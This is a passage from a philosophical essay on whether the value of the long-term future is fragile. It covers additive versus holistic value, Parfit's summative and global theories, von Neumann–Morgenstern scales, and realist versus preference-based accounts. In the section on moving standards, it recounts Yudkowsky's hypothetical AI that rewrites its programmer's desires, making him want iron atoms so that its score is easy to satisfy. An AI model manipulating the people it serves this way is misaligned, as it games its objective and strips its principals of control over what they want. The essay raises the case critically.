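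Valuing one good as a means to another can also look like a holistic preference. Imagine somebody who ultimately cares only about enjoyment and believes that conscious beings enjoy variety. This person will choose variety for conscious beings and be indifferent to it in a world without conscious beings, as in the table. But if the descriptions specify that a repetitive future and a varied one contain the same amount of enjoyment, this person will be indifferent between them, while somebody with the holistic preference will still want the variety. Schwarz therefore applies the test only to descriptions that specify everything the agent ultimately cares about.

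Goods can affect each other without violating separability. Weirich's example is a tennis professional whose past training makes future tennis more valuable. The training affects how good a given future would be, but a better future still makes the world better, whatever the past was like.

### Summative and global theories

The best-known argument for letting preferences about wholes determine value concerns individual lives. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers theories on which a person's good depends on their desires. *Summative* theories give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to its strength, and add them up. *Global* theories count only preferences about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life.

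Parfit asks you to imagine that he injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will have an extremely strong desire for another injection, and always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would mildly prefer not to be addicted. If that frustrated preference counts as −50 and each injection as +10, the summative theory implies that you are better off as an addict from the sixth morning on. Parfit finds this implausible. On a global theory, the daily desires do not count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed your preference about the addiction as a whole.

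Parfit's other case is a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. If each day of the endless life adds even a little value, enough of them will outweigh the fifty years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, and a global theory can accommodate that preference.

Chris Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* defends summative theories against both cases. Heathwood points out that it is unclear which preferences are global, since a single morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole. He also doubts that the drug case is possible. If you strongly want the injection, know that you are getting it and still want it as it happens, it is hard to see how you could fail to enjoy it. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which wanting an experience while having it makes it pleasant,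 seems to imply that you would enjoy it. If so, the addiction is not very different from looking forward to coffee every morning.

Heathwood compares the fifty wonderful years with a life twice as long and about 95% as good at each moment, which seems better. Doubling the length again, with another small drop in quality, seems to give a still better life, and enough of these steps lead to the drab life. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the drab life must be better than the fifty wonderful years.

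Heathwood's criticism of the drug case is strong, but his second argument depends on accepting every step, and a holist has a principled reason to reject some of them. Suppose that extra years add less and less to a life, up to some limit. The early doublings are still worth a 5% loss of quality, but eventually a doubling adds less than 5% and the next life is worse. A person could consistently have these preferences. Heathwood would find it odd to turn down one of the later doublings, but that judgement about which preferences are reasonable doesn't prove that holistic ones are incoherent.

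In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) argues for this sort of attitude to length. He thinks a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even gamble between living to 125 and dying at once. Both options offer 50 more years on average, so a theory that adds up equally good years ranks them equally. But somebody with one year left might get more than twenty times as much value from twenty further years, because they could raise a family. Chappell cites global preference theories as an example of the holistic approach, since they let a person ask how they would most like their whole life to go.

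Chappell then extends holism from lives to populations without basing it on anyone's preferences. One principle he explores is that things count for less when they are less distinct from one another. This would explain why replaying the same superb moment adds little to a future. It would also imply that the suffering of factory-farmed hens matters less than it seems to if their experiences are nearly identical, which he calls "somewhat disconcerting".

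### Four combinations

Whether value is holistic therefore doesn't settle whether it depends on attitudes, or vice versa.

| | Additive | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Pleasure is good whatever anyone prefers, and the value of a world is its total pleasure minus its total pain | Moore's organic unities |
| Subjectivism | Summative theories, if each desire is for a single feature | Global theories, if global preferences do not reduce to preferences about features |

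The conditions in the bottom row matter because a summative theory adds up *desires*, and a single desire can be for a whole. If someone's only desire is for a future of varied, genuine and conscious discovery, a summative theory gives no value to a future that lacks even one of these features. The theory is additive over desires but not over features of the future. Conversely, someone's global preference could be for the life with the most total pleasure, a preference that is additive over moments of pleasure.

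Parfit's theories are about what is good for one person, so a subjectivist about the value of futures has to extend them from lives to whole states. Parfit uses deception to illustrate how subjectivists and realists differ. A subjectivist thinks deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while a realist thinks they do not want it because it is bad for them.

He ends with a view that takes something from each row. He suggests that what is good for people may be to have knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting these things, and that either half has little or no value without the other. He uses this idea to explain what is wrong with a common argument for hedonism. The hedonist imagines knowledge without any enjoyment, finds it worthless, and concludes that the enjoyment supplied all the value. That conclusion follows only if the value of the whole is the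 sum of the values of its parts.

### Which values can a future do without?

Wei Dai, a writer on the philosophy of AI, made the same assumption in 2010 but stated it openly. His post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* is about "our preferences, the things we care about", which he agrees do not reduce to a few simple rules. He argues that complex preferences could still lead to a simple future. Most human wants do not scale well with resources, and a civilisation with a whole galaxy could satisfy them easily. A few might be much harder to satisfy. If so, an AI that valued only those few might achieve almost everything people want.

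He adds in a closing parenthesis that this assumes values combine additively, and that a value that does not scale would also have to be included if it multiplies one that does. Suppose the scalable value of a galaxy is a million, and a value such as novelty can contribute at most 1. If the two are added, leaving out novelty loses about a millionth of the total. If novelty is instead a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the million, leaving it out can lose everything.

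A commenter on the post observed that complexity of value fits well with anti-realism, because values that depend on human beings can inherit human complexity. That point is about how many things are valuable, but Wei Dai's proposal depends on how they combine. If two people had the same long list of preferences, but one added the items and the other multiplied them, they would disagree about whether it is safe to leave novelty out.

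## The argument that preferences can match any ranking of whole states

Realist and subjectivist holism seem to explain the same losses. A short argument with three premises suggests that they always can.

- Each effect that makes value fragile is a fact about how whole states compare in value.
- Any such comparison could also be some subject's preference.
- Subjectivism lets value follow that subject's preferences.

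If these premises are true, then whatever effect realist holism produces, some version of subjectivist holism produces too.

The effects of organic unities reduce to comparisons of whole states. We find out what enjoyment adds to reading poetry, or what John's pleasure adds to Mary's pain, by comparing the situation with and without it. To find out how much value a future loses without novelty, we compare a future with novelty to one without it, and both to a baseline such as extinction.

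Let *v* be the realist's value function, and suppose a subject, Ada, prefers one whole state to another exactly when *v* gives it the higher number. Nothing in the idea of a preference rules her out. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes a view inspired by Hume on which no preference is irrational by itself and rationality forbids only inconsistent sets of preferences. Ada's preferences are consistent because they all follow *v*. So if value depends on what Ada prefers, whole states rank exactly as they do for the realist.

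Ada can also have preferences about states in which she does not exist. People care what happens to their grandchildren after their own death, and a reader who agrees with Moore about the beautiful world without minds can prefer it to the ugly one.

Conversely, a realist can adopt any subject's ranking of whole states and claim that it is correct whatever anyone prefers. On Moore's account, the parts keep the values they have by themselves, and the value of the whole as a whole makes up the difference, which can be any number, positive or negative. The resulting theory may be hard to believe. If the subject has a passion for prime numbers, the realist has to say that a future with a prime number of planets is better even if nobody cares. But that is an objection to the content of the ranking, since a realist can adopt a ranking whether it is additive or holistic, robust or fragile.

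The match extends to the misspecification claim, as long as Ada's preferences stay fixed. How much damage an agent does with a flawed copy of *v* depends on the agent, the copy and *v* itself. Two people who accept the same *v* will agree about the damage even if one thinks *v* is correct because of Ada and the other thinks it would be correct without her.

### From a ranking to an amount

So far, Ada shares only the realist's ranking, which is not enough for the fragility thesis. Suppose she ranks the best future first, endless replay of one superb moment second, and extinction last. The values 1, 0.99 and 0 fit this ranking and make the replay almost as good as the best future, but the values 1, 0.01 and 0 also fit it and make the replay almost worthless. A longer list of futures would not solve the problem, because any change to the numbers that preserves their order also preserves the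 ranking.

A ranking can even leave unclear how the factors combine. Weirich's *Separability* cites the economist William Gorman's observation that addition and its transformations are nearly the only associative rules that keep factors separable. Multiplication of positive scores is one of these transformations, as the previous section showed using logarithms.

Gambles can distinguish the two cases. Offer Ada a choice between the replay for certain and a coin toss between the best future and extinction. If the replay is worth 0.99 to her, she takes it, and if it is worth 0.01, she takes the coin toss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed that comparisons of gambles yield a numerical value function if they satisfy four axioms:

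- *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. (A prospect can be a certain future or a gamble.)
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise.

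Moorhouse and MacAskill apply these axioms to moral views, so "better" means better according to the view in question. For Ada, "better" means preferred, but the mathematics is the same.

The axioms justify the scale from the first section, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. For any future in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability *p* for which a gamble with chance *p* of the best future, and extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting the in-between future for certain. Only one probability has this property, because independence implies that a higher chance of the best future is always better. The value of the in-between future is *p*. The value of any gamble is then the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values.

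Conversely, if someone assigns any numbers at all to whole states and always prefers the gamble with the higher average, their preferences satisfy all four axioms. So if the realist thinks that goodness comes in definite amounts, Ada can match the amounts as well as the order.

The zero point still affects what counts as losing "nearly all" the value. We can choose the zero and the unit of a value function, as we can for a temperature scale. Suppose extinction is at 0, the best feasible future is at 1, and the worst is as far below extinction as the best is above it. If we move the zero to the worst future and leave the best at 1, extinction rises to 0.5, a future worth 0.59 rises to about 0.80, and one worth 0.066 rises to about 0.53. The fall from the second of these futures to the third removes 89% of the value on the original scale and a third on the new one, although every preference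 between gambles is the same. The fragility thesis is about value above extinction, or above some similar baseline at which nothing of worth exists. Realists and subjectivists both have to choose where to put the zero.

Someone can be a thorough holist about what happens within a future and still accept independence, even though independence is itself a kind of separability. It requires the comparison between A and B to stay the same whatever the gamble would otherwise give. Novelty and consciousness can occur in the same future, where each can affect what the other is worth, but the possible outcomes of a gamble never occur together. If the best future comes about, extinction does not, so no whole contains both.

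Some philosophers doubt that preferences between gambles measure what we want them to. Weirich takes utilities to be strengths of desire, which preferences can reveal but do not define. A realist could similarly hold that a future contains a certain amount of goodness whether or not anyone considers gambles about it. Neither view prevents the match, because a subject could have strengths of desire proportional to the realist's amounts of goodness.

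### The loss of one factor

Suppose a future has five factors, such as novelty, knowledge, friendship, beauty and consciousness, each scored between 0 and 1, and its value is the product of the scores. If every score is 0.9, the value is about 0.59. If novelty then falls to 0.1, the value falls to about 0.066, although the average score falls only from 0.9 to 0.74.

| | All five factors at 0.9 | Novelty at 0.1, the rest at 0.9 |
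|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Value of the future | 0.59 | 0.066 |
| Realist reading | As good as a 59% chance of the best future, whatever anyone prefers | As good as a 6.6% chance of the best future, whatever anyone prefers |
| Subjectivist reading | Ada is indifferent between this future and a 59% chance of the best one | Ada is indifferent between this future and a 6.6% chance of the best one |

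Each gamble leads to either the best future or extinction. The numbers are the same on both readings, and losing novelty removes 89% of the value. If value were the average score, the same loss would remove about 18%.

On Moore's account, all of the 0.59 would belong to the future as a whole. In this model, a future that scores 0 on four of the five factors is worth nothing, whatever it scores on the fifth, so no factor has value separately. On Korsgaard and Dancy's account, the value would belong to the factors instead, but by Hurka's equivalence the total is the same.

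A value of 0.066 may not be "almost nothing", and Yudkowsky's verdicts on the three minds seem harsher than this. But the model allows for greater losses, because a novelty score of 0.01 would leave a value of 0.0066. The loss depends on how low the novelty score falls as well as how the factors combine, and the product rule specifies only the latter.

The rule is also demanding when nothing has gone badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth at least 0.9. A future with five scores of 0.9 is mostly-great, but it would need five scores of about 0.98 to be near-best.

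When the five scores in their toy model are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. The same assumptions imply a median of about 0.009. Hardly any futures could reach a perfect score, but even if we count 0.48 as the best feasible result, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 7% of that, and fewer than 2% of futures are worth at least half of it.

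These figures also depend on the scores being independent. If the civilisations that protected friendship also tended to protect novelty, high scores would occur together more often and very good futures would be more common. The model makes no assumption about what makes a value function correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill intend it for moral views in general, and they point out that even many non-consequentialist views can rank outcomes as the axioms require. They suggest that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one of very diverse, happy, engineered drones. A realist can say that such futures lack something good, and Ada can say that they lack something she wants.

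However, a product doesn't always indicate an organic unity. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, is also multiplicative. Total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so an enormous future is worth very little if its inhabitants have almost no wellbeing. Yet this view also just adds up the value of each life. Whether a value function counts as additive depends on whether we treat lives or dimensions such as size and quality as the parts.

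Ada's attitude to risk could make the figures misleading. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which Filipović mentions, allows people to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose Ada is cautious in this way, treating a probability *p* of the best future, with extinction otherwise, as if it were *p* squared. If the damaged future is really worth 0.066 to her, she will need about a 26% chance of the best future, rather than 6.6%, to give it up, since 0.26 squared is roughly 0.066. Anyone who ignored her caution would conclude that she valued the damaged future at 0.26. Her preferences break the independence axiom, but a realist could hold that risk makes gambles worse in this way, so the two could still agree.

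### What preferences over wholes leave out

Moore's theory ranks whole states but also gives values to their parts, and some critics may think that Ada cannot match the values of the parts. Heathwood introduces organic unities by asking how the value of a person's life is related to the value of its days. Ranking every possible life would not answer this question. Similarly, Moore can say that John's pleasure is still good in itself when he enjoys Mary's pain, and we cannot tell whether Ada agrees from her preferences between whole situations.

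This is a real difference, but fragility depends only on what a future is worth with novelty and without it. Knowing the separate value of novelty would help us work out those two values only if we already knew how to calculate the value of a whole from the values of its parts, and holists think we cannot take that calculation for granted. The value of a part may affect which emotions are fitting, as Hurka argued about deserved punishment. But two people can agree that a future is worth 0.066 even if one regrets a particular element of it more than the other.

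Preferences over whole states also determine the values of some parts, because some parts could exist without the rest. Suppose people could settle two planets. A future in which they settle only one is itself a whole state, so Ada has preferences about it. If she values each planet alone at 0.3 and both together at 1, the separate values add up to 0.6, and Moore would attribute the remaining 0.4 to the whole as a whole. We can therefore identify an organic unity in Moore's sense from her preferences, without a separate list of what the parts are worth.

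This doesn't work for features such as novelty. A planet could exist by itself, but novelty has to belong to something, such as a piece of music or a thought. For features like this, Ada's preferences over whole states leave the values of parts so open that those values put no limit on what whole states can be worth.

The four states in the previous section's table, with values of 100, 1, 0 and 0, show why. We can treat the parts of a state as claims that are true in it. The smallest useful claims each rule out just one of the four states.

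| Claim | Value of the claim |
|---|---|
| The future is not both conscious and varied | −66⅓ |
| The future is not both conscious and repetitive | 32⅔ |
| The future is not both unconscious and varied | 33⅔ |
| The future is not both unconscious and repetitive | 33⅔ |

In each state, three of these claims are true. In the conscious and varied state, only the claim in the top row is false, and the numbers for the other three add up to 32⅔ + 33⅔ + 33⅔ = 100. In the conscious and repetitive state, the numbers for the true claims add up to −66⅓ + 33⅔ + 33⅔ = 1. For each unconscious state, the sum is 0. No two claims share any content, so the sum does not count anything twice.

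For any finite list of two or more states, the number for each claim is the sum of all the states' values divided by one less than the number of states, minus the value of the state that the claim rules out. Here the total is 101, a third of it is 33⅔, and subtracting 100 gives −66⅓. So we can write any value function on such a list, however holistic, as a sum over parts of this kind.

These sums don't explain why a future is good, because we derived the values of the claims from the values of the states. A realist who wants the values of parts to explain the values of wholes will therefore reject the recipe. But the argument for matching depends only on the values of the wholes, which the recipe doesn't change.

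### Describing the same states differently

The recipe uses peculiar parts, but more natural ones can sometimes restore additivity. In a ranking that resembles Kant's view of happiness, a virtuous and happy person is worth 6, a virtuous and unhappy one 4, a vicious and unhappy one 2, and a vicious and happy one 0. Happiness is not separable from virtue here, because it raises the value if the person is virtuous and lowers it if they are vicious. But if we describe the same four cases by whether the person is virtuous and whether they get what they deserve, virtue contributes 4, desert contributes 2, and the sums are correct in every case.

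This treatment does not work for severe fragility. If two independent yes-or-no features give an additive value function for four states, we can divide the states into two pairs with the same total. (In Kant's case, the best and worst states total 6, and so do the two in the middle.) With values of 100, 1, 0 and 0, the pair that includes the 100 totals at least 100, and the other totals at most 1. So no pair of independent features will make this function additive, however we describe them. The previous section made it additive by using "experienced novelty", but that feature is not independent of consciousness.

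The philosopher John Broome has examined how far redescription can go. In his example, as Filipović presents it, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains just to stay at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity and no value function can represent them. The usual solution is to count staying at home with and without cowardice as two different outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

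Broome worries that, with this solution, transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a good return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can remove this circle by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, and we can do the same for any other circle.

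Maurice's case causes no trouble for preferences over whole states. A whole state includes everything that happens, so staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is a different whole state from staying at home after turning down a trip to Rome. The same is true of many apparent violations of independence. Suppose two people have an equal claim to the last seat in a lifeboat. Somebody might prefer tossing a coin to just giving one of them the seat, although it would be equally good for either to survive. This seems to violate independence, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes should be no better than either. But if fairness matters, surviving after a fair toss is a better outcome than surviving by favouritism, and these are different whole states because a whole state includes the toss.

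When we replace happiness with desert, we change the list of features but keep the same four states, in the same order and with the same values. Splitting Maurice's outcome in two, by contrast, adds a new item to rank, and his preferences about it could be anything.

To prevent the requirement from becoming empty, Broome would count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This conflicts with the view that no preference is irrational by itself. It may also threaten the premise that any comparison could be a subject's preference, at least for subjectivists who count only rational preferences. That problem arises for subjects with arbitrary preferences, such as Herb, but not for Ada, because the realist's *v* gives two futures different values only if one is better, and on Broome's account a difference in goodness can justify a preference.

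Filipović doubts that anyone can apply Broome's rule without arguing in a circle. Suppose Maurice won't stay at home because he would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them. Whether this feeling justifies distinguishing two ways of staying at home depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home, but to know that, we must already know whether the distinction is rational. Filipović suggests that we could stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity do not apply in every domain. If they did not apply to whole futures, there would be no value function and no scale from 0 to 1, but this would be as much of a problem for a realist with a cyclical ranking as for a subject with cyclical preferences.

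### Futures that no single number fits

Many realists think that some goods are incomparable. For example, there might be a future devoted to contemplation and another devoted to exploration, where neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the future of exploration, such as one more marvellous discovery, would make it the better of the two, so if it still isn't better, they were not equally good.

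Preferences can be incomplete in the same way. Ada may have no preference between contemplation and exploration, and still have none after the extra discovery is added. If she has to choose, she will pick one, but this doesn't show that she preferred it, because she might have picked just as readily after a small change in either direction. So incomparability does not refute the premise that any comparison could be a preference, as long as preferences can be incomplete.

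Incomparability does rule out giving each future a single number, which is why Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only complete moral views. But we can use a range of numbers instead. Suppose Ada prefers endless replay to a 2% chance of the best future, prefers an 8% chance to the replay, and has no settled preference for chances in between. The replay's value then ranges from 0.02 to 0.08. We can represent her preferences by a set of value functions and say that one future is better than another only if it has a higher value on every function in the set. The replay is still far worse than the best future, because its value is at most 0.08 on any of these functions.

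Other goods may be comparable but impossible to trade against each other. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, uses "Superiority" for the view that some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another. Suppose one conscious life is better than any number of beautiful planets that nobody ever sees. If each planet added the same positive amount, however small, enough of them would outweigh the life. The two simple ways to avoid this have different implications for the gamble scale.

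One option is to make each extra planet worth less than the last. If the first is worth 0.01, the second 0.005, the third 0.0025 and so on, together they will never be worth more than 0.02. Continuity still holds, and every future still has a numerical value. But the value of one more planet now depends on how many there already are, so the planets are no longer separable.

The other way is to rank futures by their conscious lives and use beauty only to break ties. A future with beauty but no conscious lives is then better than extinction but worse than any chance of the best future, however small. Its value would have to be above 0 but below every positive probability. No ordinary number meets both conditions, so continuity fails. We can instead give each future a pair of numbers, one for conscious lives and one for beauty, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. Ada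 could have preferences of this kind, just as a realist could believe in a value of this kind.

Under the tie-breaking rule, a future without consciousness is worth less than any fraction of the best one. This extreme fragility does not require an organic unity, since lives and planets each add up in the normal way. But the rule can explain only one such loss. If consciousness is superior to everything else combined, including novelty, then a future that loses novelty still has the superior good. Novelty cannot also be superior to everything else, because each would then have to outrank the other. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that several different losses would each be disastrous still has to assume that the goods interact.

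Barrington shows that, given modest further assumptions, Superiority is incompatible with separability between people, the principle that when we compare two outcomes we may ignore people whose welfare and existence are the same in both. Those assumptions must exclude the tie-breaking rule, which makes one good superior to another and still allows us to ignore unaffected people. Anybody who accepts the assumptions and believes in superior goods therefore has a reason to give up separability. The proof concerns the structure of the ranking, so it applies whether or not the ranking comes from preferences.

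### Possible preferences and actual ones

Ada is invented, so the argument shows only that a subject *could* have preferences that match the realist's value function. Subjectivists usually think that value depends on what particular subjects want, such as living human beings, or on what those people would want under ideal conditions, rather than on what some possible subject might want. The premise that subjectivism lets value follow a subject's preferences is therefore true of subjectivism as a general type of theory, but a specific version may not count Ada's preferences.

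Suppose, for example, that value depends on what humans would prefer after full reflection, and that they would all add the worth of novelty to the worth of everything else. On this version of subjectivism, losing novelty would be disastrous only if novelty alone supplied nearly all the value. A realist could agree about what everyone would prefer and still hold that value is fragile, because realists allow that everyone might be wrong. A different version of subjectivism would have agreed with the realist about fragility.

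The match also doesn't show that fragility is equally likely on both views. Both can allow a value function on which losing one factor leaves 6.6% of the value of the best future, or one on which it leaves 80%. A realist who accepts the 6.6% figure needs a reason to think that the goods form such a demanding whole. A subjectivist needs a reason to think that the relevant people have such demanding preferences, and what those people would choose is direct evidence about this. Suppose that, after careful thought and with no special fear of risk, they would refuse to exchange endless replay for a 50% chance of the best future. Then the replay is worth at least half as much as the best future by their standards. A realist could reply that they are mistaken, but a subjectivist who makes value depend on those people could not.

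## When preferences change or people disagree

A preference always belongs to somebody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, this distinguishes "Ada prefers X to Y" from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, although the two relations seem to have the same logical structure. The argument for matching relied only on that structure and covered only one fixed set of preferences, Ada's. The match seems most likely to fail when her preferences change or her neighbour disagrees with her, because realist value stays the same when people change.

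### People who no longer mind

Two possible futures have equally many people. In world A, they lead varied lives full of discovery. In world B, everyone repeats a single superb experience forever, and somebody has altered them so that they feel no boredom and would turn down a varied life.

Suppose that a realist gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.01, because the realist calculates value by multiplying factors, one of which is novelty. Suppose also that the preferences of people alive today match these numbers, but B's inhabitants would give B a 1 and A only 0.3 because of its constant interruptions.

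| What fixes value | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Realist holism: nobody's preferences | 1 | 0.01 |
| Our present preferences | 1 | 0.01 |
| The preferences of B's inhabitants | 0.3 | 1 |
| In each world, the preferences of its own inhabitants | 1 | 1 |
| What B's inhabitants would prefer on reflection, if they would come to mind the repetition | 1 | 0.01 |
| What B's inhabitants would prefer on reflection, if they would not | 0.3 | 1 |

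Under subjectivism tied to our present preferences, the full loss of value remains. People can have preferences about futures where nobody shares them, just as parents can hope their children never join a cult, however contented its members are. This conclusion requires people today to want variety for its own sake, because nobody in B is bored.

If the preferences of B's inhabitants determine the value of both worlds, A falls short, and adding variety to B would make B worse. Their values may be as fragile as ours but have a different ideal. The loss disappears only if we judge each world by the preferences of the people in it.

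The match still holds here, even though realist holism condemns B and a natural form of subjectivism approves of it. A whole state includes what the people in it want, so a rule that values A and B equally because everyone in them gets what they want is a value function on whole states. A realist can adopt this rule by holding that it is good for people to get what they want, whatever anyone thinks about the matter. Whether altering people can remove the loss depends on whether the standard changes along with them, and both realists and subjectivists can say that it does or that it doesn't.

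Many subjectivists would go by idealised preferences, the ones people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This may not change the verdict of B's inhabitants, who could remember what variety was like, reason impeccably and still not want it back. Van Roojen (1996), in a review of work on preference utilitarianism, includes "appropriate emotional responsiveness" among the usual ideal conditions. If people ought to be bored by endless repetition, B's inhabitants fail this condition, and their idealised selves might condemn B. But then the subjectivist has assumed that repetition deserves boredom, which is close to the judgement that idealised preferences were supposed to explain.

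Van Roojen also argues that idealising leaves no good reason to favour the preferences of actual people. If everyone would agree under ideal conditions, it makes no difference whose preferences we start from. If they would not, nothing in the conditions implies that actual people are right rather than merely possible people, so we should be relativists. B would then get one verdict relative to us and another relative to its inhabitants.

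### Standards that move and standards that stay fixed

If the standard changes along with people, the easiest way to improve a future may be to change what people want. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines an AI told to do what its programmer wants. The AI assigns a score of 20 to a state in which the programmer weakly wants X and 20 units of X exist, and 60 to a state in which the programmer strongly wants Y and 30 units of Y exist. X is hard to obtain, but Y might be iron atoms, so the AI turns the programmer into someone who strongly wants iron atoms and then makes lots of them. Capping the scores wouldn't help, because the AI would still do best if the programmer wanted something it could certainly supply. Forbidding it to change the programmer would prevent it from even talking to them, since talking changes people.

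Yudkowsky thinks people do not judge futures in this way. If they did, they would be glad to let someone make them want something easy to get. He compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. He believes humans are like the first calculator, because they ask a fixed question about things like how to protect their friends and how everyone can have more fun. So although Carlsmith regards him as an anti-realist, Yudkowsky can condemn B just as a realist would.

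A commenter on the essay objected that people do make their desires easier to satisfy, for example by studying ascetic philosophies. Another replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means and keep their ultimate values. That reply may not cover every case. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy a preference by changing it instead of changing the facts. Helping a widower to stop longing for his wife's return might be an example. But unlike B's inhabitants, who approve of their alteration only because someone has altered them, the widower may well want the help before he gets it, so it can also be good by a fixed standard.

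The difficulty with a fixed standard is choosing when to fix it. One commenter asked what an AI should do if someone reprogrammed everybody to like murder, including their own. Another answered that the AI should change them back or stop the killing some other way, and refused to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. Someone replied that a time traveller from 1800 could dismiss modern arguments against slavery in the same way.

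Yudkowsky allows for moral improvement. He thinks arguments can change people's ultimate values, and even what they count as a moral argument, but that all of this develops from a particular starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a person whose preferences change late in life meant something different by "should" before the change, or was wrong either before or after it.

A subjectivist who wants to condemn B and still allow for progress has to distinguish changing your mind from having it changed for you. They could accept only changes that people make for reasons their earlier selves could have recognised. This would rule out B if a machine had removed everyone's boredom overnight, but it might not if the inhabitants had argued themselves into B over a thousand years, one plausible step at a time.

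### The object of a preference and its satisfaction

Suppose we want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two views about what is then good. On the satisfaction reading, which Österberg defends, it is good that we get what we want. On the object reading, which Rabinowicz defends, the forest's survival is itself good, and our preference makes it so.

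The two readings can imply the same thing about how well any person's life goes. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, points out that each satisfied desire can add the same amount to a person's wellbeing on either reading. The readings differ on which things are good for the person. If Ronnie wants to dance at a party, the combination of his desire and his dancing is good for him on the satisfaction reading, while just the dancing is good for him on the object reading.

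The difference matters much more for futures in which people want other things. In *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish version of the joint paper, Rabinowicz (1996) considers the common objection that if value is based on preferences, the rainforest would become worthless if people stopped caring about it. He thinks this objection succeeds only against the satisfaction reading, which judges an imagined case by the preferences people would have in it. The object reading judges the case by the preferences we actually have *about* it, so if we want the forest to survive even in a world where nobody cares about it, its survival is good in that world too.

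The same reasoning applies to B. On the object reading, our preference for varied lives makes B nearly worthless even though its inhabitants are content. On the satisfaction reading, B is excellent, and counting our objections barely lowers its value. Suppose that 10 people alive today want the future to be varied, that 1,000 people will live in it, and that each satisfied preference counts as +1 and each frustrated one as −1. A satisfies everyone, for a total of 1,010. B satisfies its 1,000 inhabitants and frustrates the 10, for a total of 990, or about 98% of A's.

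The philosopher Krister Bykvist suggested comparing the object reading to the metre. People fix the length of a metre by a standard, such as a metal bar in Paris. If the bar had been longer, an umbrella that is actually a metre long would still have been a metre long, although people would have called it less than a metre long. Similarly, our preferences fix what counts as valuable, and we apply this standard to every possible world, including those in which people have other preferences.

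Sven Danielsson objected that if the same things would be valuable whatever people preferred, value does not seem to depend on preferences. Rabinowicz replied that value is relative to a perspective, which people can usually leave unstated because they share it. B is nearly worthless in every possible world relative to our perspective, but excellent in every possible world relative to that of its inhabitants. On this view, value still depends on preferences because a different perspective would yield different values.

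This is very close to realism in its results. Torbjörn Tännsjö described the object reading as a list of objective goods combined with a theory about where value comes from. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) deny that it is a form of utilitarianism, because preferences only determine which things are valuable, and neither the preferences nor their satisfaction is among those things. They also doubt that Rabinowicz has to think people project value onto the world. Philosophers who think actual human responses determine which things are green do not usually conclude that colours are unreal. But even if the view's list of goods looks realist, the view is still subjectivist on the definition in the first section if preferences *make* things good.

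Rabinowicz's appeal to actual preferences is less secure than it seems, because if B comes about, its inhabitants will be actual people with actual preferences. If those preferences also count, B would be nearly worthless as long as we avoided it but much better if we brought it about. A subjectivist can escape this result by counting only the preferences of people alive now, but then needs a reason to favour present people over future ones, as well as actual people over merely possible ones. Rabinowicz defends his focus on actual people by asking why he should care about perspectives that nobody has. That is a fair question about merely possible people, but if B is going to happen, its inhabitants will have such a perspective.

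### When nobody is left

A world that never contains any minds has no preferences to satisfy, so nothing in it can be good on the satisfaction reading. McNaughton and Garrard observe that such a world can be valuable on the object reading. If people in the actual world prefer Moore's beautiful world without minds to his ugly one, the beautiful world is better, even though nobody exists in either to prefer it.

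Extinction is different because there were once people with preferences. If humanity dies out in a thousand years and forests cover the cities, as some of the last people hoped, the whole state includes both their hope and its fulfilment. A satisfaction theorist who counts the preferences of the dead can therefore find some value in the forests, while one who counts only preferences held at the time cannot.

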